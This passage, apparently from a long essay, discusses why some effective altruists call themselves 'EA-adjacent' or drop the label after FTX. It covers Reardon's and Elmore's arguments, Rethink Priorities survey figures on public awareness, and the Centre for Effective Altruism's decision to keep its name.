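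Self-interest is another reason to drop the name. One reader thought that effective altruists have become more evasive because more of them are near power, where people often avoid saying what they think. conflictaverse answered that politicians are quick to claim a label that voters like, so being near power would explain the silence only if the name were already unpopular. A job applicant told CEA that she had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put "EA" on her résumé.

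It is hard to say which of these reasons matters most, partly because people may not know their own. One member who sometimes says "EA-adjacent" listed four possible motives: thinking of real effective altruists as more hardcore, tracking status without noticing, worrying about future jobs, and wanting to be liked by whoever was listening. This member suspected that the name's status might be the main reason, even when they credited more flattering ones, such as protecting an organisation or persuading someone to care about AI safety. The same may be true of other people's explanations.

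### What they still do

In practice, dropping the name matters only if the commitments go with it. Matthew Yglesias, an American political journalist who usually writes about the movement as a sympathetic outsider, has given a tenth of the subscription revenue from his newsletter, *Slow Boring*, to charities that GiveWell recommends. The bed nets this money buys protect children as well as any others. Dahlgren is still concerned about existential risk but has not kept up the giving. conflictaverse went through "serious soul searching", still works in the field, and is more likely to admit a connection to the movement when an outsider mocks it.

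The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman has gone further by co-founding the School for Moral Ambition, which recruits professionals to leave comfortable jobs and work on problems such as smoking and factory farming. It looks for problems that are "sizable, solvable and sorely overlooked", which match effective altruism's criteria of scale, tractability and neglectedness. Chappell asked why critics who share the movement's goals hadn't started a rival that does better. Bregman's school is about the nearest thing to one, but it is too new for anyone to say whether it does better.

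The label matters even less for Dustin Moskovitz, because he affects charities mainly through what he funds. In 2024 his foundation, Good Ventures, stopped supporting several of the movement's more unusual causes, including wild animal welfare, partly because he no longer wanted to put time and reputation into defending them. It continued to fund malaria nets and AI safety. Some of the projects it dropped had few other donors, so the decision harmed the people working on them far more than members calling themselves "EA-adjacent" did.

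People who left to campaign for a pause in AI development have changed their work as well as how they describe themselves. One of them wrote on the EA Forum that the campaign group PauseAI has to welcome supporters who don't share all the movement's beliefs, and that much of the movement is hostile to public campaigning and too close to the AI industry. But this campaigner still explains the connection when asked and endorses the principles, saying "It's important to me to defend the values!"

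Holly Elmore, who used to work at Rethink Priorities, has argued that ordinary members should consider leaving the movement. She says a small group of insiders controls the money and decides what counts as effective, so anyone who uses the name shares responsibility for what the insiders do. In her view, members who keep protesting that they aren't that sort of effective altruist should ask whether the name describes them. A member who works on global development replied that he calls himself an effective altruist because he wants to find the best ways to help people, and that he had never committed to as much as she had.

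Elmore is right that a few donors hold a lot of power, but her conclusion doesn't follow for everyone. Someone whose salary comes from Coefficient Giving has reason to feel implicated in its choices, but a nurse who gives a tenth of her pay to bednets because she read a book isn't responsible for what a foundation does about AI, whether or not she calls herself an effective altruist.

### Why some members keep it

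*General support for “General EA”*, a July 2023 post by an organiser of the movement's New York conference, gives the fullest defence of the name. He calls himself a feminist and an effective altruist because both terms accurately describe what he cares about, and he doesn't treat either as an identity or a sign of membership. He thinks work on AI is the most important thing he can do, splits his donations about equally between AI and global health, and doubts that animal suffering matters as much as many of his colleagues believe. He sees this disagreement as a reason to keep a name that covers everyone, since he may be the one who is wrong.

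He also rejects the complaint that "effective altruism" insults everybody else's altruism, since people who call themselves environmentalists don't imply that everyone else is against the environment. But "environmentalist" only describes what a person supports, and a group that called itself the Effective Environmentalists would annoy other environmentalists. He partly admits this in a footnote, saying that the exact parallel would be "effective altruismist".

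His practical argument is stronger. Any name that accurately describes comparing charities will offend people whose charities do badly, and he has seen long lists of alternatives without finding an obviously better one. David Moss of Rethink Priorities added that the term may well be tarnished, but that promoting careers, charities and AI safety separately gives up the advantage of a single established name. Moss didn't think anyone could tell which disadvantage was larger without testing.

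Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian nonprofit and attended the movement's New York conference in October 2026, described effective altruism as "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", eNCA reported. Toner made nearly the same point in 2014 to argue against the label, so people who share the values can evidently either use the name or decline it.

### Whether "EA-adjacent" makes things worse

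As an April Fools' joke in 2023, the staff who run the EA Forum announced that they were renaming it. Lizka (2023), in *It's "The EA-Adjacent Forum" now*, explained that although the staff worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, they had "deep disagreements" with the movement and weren't comfortable calling themselves EAs. The joke worked because many readers had heard colleagues say the same thing seriously.

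Matt Reardon argued against dropping the name in "EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma" (April 2025), after reading interviews in which prominent people, including Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell, sounded as if they barely knew the movement. He says that people who happily called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 began saying "EA-adjacent" afterwards, although most still thought the same of the ideas and of nearly everyone they worked with.

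Reardon accepts that some people quietly stop using the name, but he objects to evasive answers when someone asks them directly. A person who knows enough to ask usually knows enough to see through the evasion, so the speaker looks dishonest and is still associated with the movement. Reardon suggests that an executive could say she tries to avoid ideological labels, knows the movement well and has colleagues who belong to it. This answer would take ten seconds and give a reporter nothing to contradict.

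Reardon considers several explanations for why intelligent people don't do this. They may have hired timid public relations advisers, or learned at university to fear guilt by association. They may have privately decided that "effective altruist" means a ruthless utilitarian, so that they can truthfully deny being one, even though the person asking means someone who goes to the conferences. His main explanation is emotional. Within about a decade, the movement had grown from student clubs to having what looked like more than $40 billion. It then lost over half of that in a few days, and its best-known donor turned out to be a criminal. People who had built their lives around the movement assumed that everyone else blamed them, though Reardon thinks the rest of the world had hardly noticed them. He labelled all this "incomplete speculation".

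His readers found several weaknesses. One had worked in the field in Britain before 2020 and remembered many people there already declining the label. The newcomer who expected strangers to picture a tech worker joined after FTX collapsed, so the collapse can't have traumatised him into dropping a name he had never used. Another reader had identified as an effective altruist for years and now felt "post-EA". This reader saw no reason to mention the movement in every conversation about comparing charities, since people outside it compare charities too, and thought the executives' remarks were a polite way of saying "I don't want to talk about EA", which a listener would understand as a boundary, not a factual claim.

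That last defence is fine at a dinner party, but readers of an interview see only the printed words, and many will take them as statements of fact.

Reardon objected to people who avoid all labels, arguing that nobody who is asked about Nazism says "I don't do labels". A reader answered that the comparison actually supports people who avoid labels. Many people who detest fascists would still hesitate to call themselves "antifascists", because the word suggests that they belong to particular groups and go to particular protests. "Effective altruist" can have similar unwanted associations, so declining the word isn't always evasive, though refusing to say what you believe usually is.

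Reardon is therefore right about evasive answers but probably wrong that FTX explains most of why people distance themselves from effective altruism. His argument also applies to fewer people than his title suggests, because most of the 31% in the survey who stopped saying "EA" weren't evading a reporter's questions and may never have misled anyone.

In a footnote he mentions a different drawback, which affects the people who keep the name. Suppose 105 people call themselves effective altruists, 100 respectable and five scoundrels. A stranger who meets one at random has about a 5% chance of meeting a scoundrel. If 60 of the respectable ones start calling themselves "EA-adjacent" instead, the chance rises to 11%, though nobody has behaved any worse. The name then looks more embarrassing, which gives the remaining 40 more reason to drop it. The numbers are invented, but the effect only requires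 that people with reputations to protect drop the name sooner than people without them.

### What the public thinks

A survey of about 5,600 American adults, which Rethink Priorities ran from February to April 2025, supports Reardon's claim that outsiders had barely noticed the movement. About 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% also claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When asked to explain effective altruism in their own words, only about 1% showed that they clearly knew what it was, or 1–2% on a looser standard. Many more people (20%) had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had embarrassed the movement.

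Among Americans who did know about effective altruism, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated it lower on average than those who hadn't, so the scandal did hurt the movement's reputation. Still, an effective altruist who told one of these Americans about their affiliation would have been more than twice as likely to please as to offend them.

One per cent of 5,600 people is only 56, so the percentages could easily be off by 13 points in either direction. The previous year's survey, *Pulse 2024*, shows how unstable results from such small groups are. Among the 39 people who clearly knew about the movement, 51% were positive and 38% negative. Nine people mentioned FTX when explaining effective altruism. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of those who had heard of it and felt negative. Rethink Priorities didn't find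 a reliable change between the two years.

Both surveys support Reardon's claim about the general public in early 2025. They are weaker evidence about the people whose opinions an effective altruist is likely to worry about. The researchers' other work suggests that more than 10% of students at elite American universities may have heard of the movement, and the share must be higher among congressional aides who work on AI. Strangers' approval of the movement does little to help a candidate for a job in a senator's office if the senator objects to it.

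The surveys also predate the Defense Department's slogan and the White House memo about shrimp by a year and a half. Republican opinion was already becoming less favorable before then. Among Republicans who hadn't heard of effective altruism, 59% liked a short description of it in 2024, but only 50% did by early 2025. The figure for Democrats fell from 73% to 67%. The official campaign against the movement has probably made many more people aware of it, and they will have heard the hostile version first. A civil servant who kept quiet about her reading habits in 2025 might have been needlessly anxious, but by the autumn of 2026 she would have had a much better reason to keep quiet.

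### Organisations and the name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but its old name had never contained the words "effective altruism", so the change isn't clear evidence of distancing. The funder said it changed its name because it had grown from advising one couple to helping many donors give. A coefficient is a multiplier, and the word also contains "co", for collaboration, and "efficient". The old name had also drawn two years of hostile coverage in Washington. If the funder hoped to escape this, it didn't succeed, because critics continued to attack it under the new name.

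The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had to decide whether to keep its name. When its board looked for a new chief executive after FTX collapsed, it was open to a change of direction, but Zach Robinson, whom it chose, decided against one. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024), he wrote that effective altruism is bigger than any one cause and "is not AI safety". In *Stewardship* (2025), he ruled out renaming CEA, breaking it up or turning it into an AI organisation.

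Robinson thought the movement had been in "a defensive crouch" since FTX and had let its critics define it. Rethink Priorities had found that few people knew much about effective altruism, so he concluded that most of the public hadn't made up its mind and that CEA could still influence public opinion. He wanted members to be able to work outside the movement "without needing to hide or disguise their ideas or associations". A better reputation would also help CEA find donors and recruits. If the name's unpopularity keeps members quiet, and their silence is part of the reason it stays unpopular, CEA is the obvious one to speak up first because it can't drop the name.

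In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026), a former CEA employee, agrees that the movement needs somebody to look after it but objects to making growth the centre of CEA's plan. hbesceli thinks the first question should be whether the movement lives up to its own principles, and sees serious reasons to worry that it has become "more ideological and less truth-seeking". A better advertising campaign would make no difference to somebody like conflictaverse, who left because CEA's answers were poor. Robinson could reply that the public can't judge the movement's principles until someone explains them. Both are right about different people, but members who have lost trust in CEA are the least likely to believe its publicity.

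The Centre for Effective Altruism reports that participation in its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, more than twice its target, but that its work to repair the name hadn't yet changed anything outside the community. It thinks the movement's reputation has stabilised but doesn't claim credit for that. It had planned to expand its communications staff from one person to seven that year, but hired five, lost three and ended with three. Some candidates were nervous about joining because of the damage to the name.

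CEA had more success with a joke post on 1 April 2025, in which its staff announced that CEA would no longer identify as an effective altruism organisation but would keep the same people, methods and goals. The post became one of the most popular in the Forum's history. The applicant who hadn't wanted "EA" on her résumé read it, felt embarrassed, and applied for a job at CEA.
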